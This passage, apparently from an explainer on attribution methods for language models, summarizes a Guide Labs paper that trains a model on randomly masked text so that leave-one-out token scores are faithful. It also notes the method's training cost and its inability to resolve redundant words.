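### Training a model for removal

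*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, traces this last problem to the way developers train models. It starts from the question users usually have, which is what would happen if a word were missing or very different. A gradient predicts the effect of such an edit only if the model is nearly linear between the original input and the edited one, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this. Removing the word measures the right change, but usually gives the model an input unlike its training data. The same objection applies to the end-of-text tokens in the tests of CAGE and DeltaTrace.

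The paper sets two conditions for faithful scores, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effects of a specified set of edits to within a stated tolerance, which gradients can fail to do. Validity means that the model's training included inputs edited in this way, which it may not have if the edits are deletions.

The proposed remedy is to train the model on masked text from the start. For each training text, the procedure draws a masking level between 0 and 1, uses it as the probability of replacing each token with a mask token, and trains the model to restore the missing tokens. A token's score is the logit with the token present minus the logit with it masked. This is leave-one-out, but applied to a model trained on many such masked inputs. Because training covers every level of masking, it should also include inputs like those late in a deletion test, when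 most of the text is gone. BERT was also trained on masked text, but with only a small part of each text missing.

Guide Labs trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, in this way, along with other changes meant to make it interpretable. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the method requires substantial training, and it can help with an existing next-token model only if that model is trained further with masked inputs.

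Masked training doesn't solve the redundancy problem. If two words can each replace the other, both still score zero when masked one at a time. Masking them together would show that they matter, and a model trained at every masking level can handle that input too.
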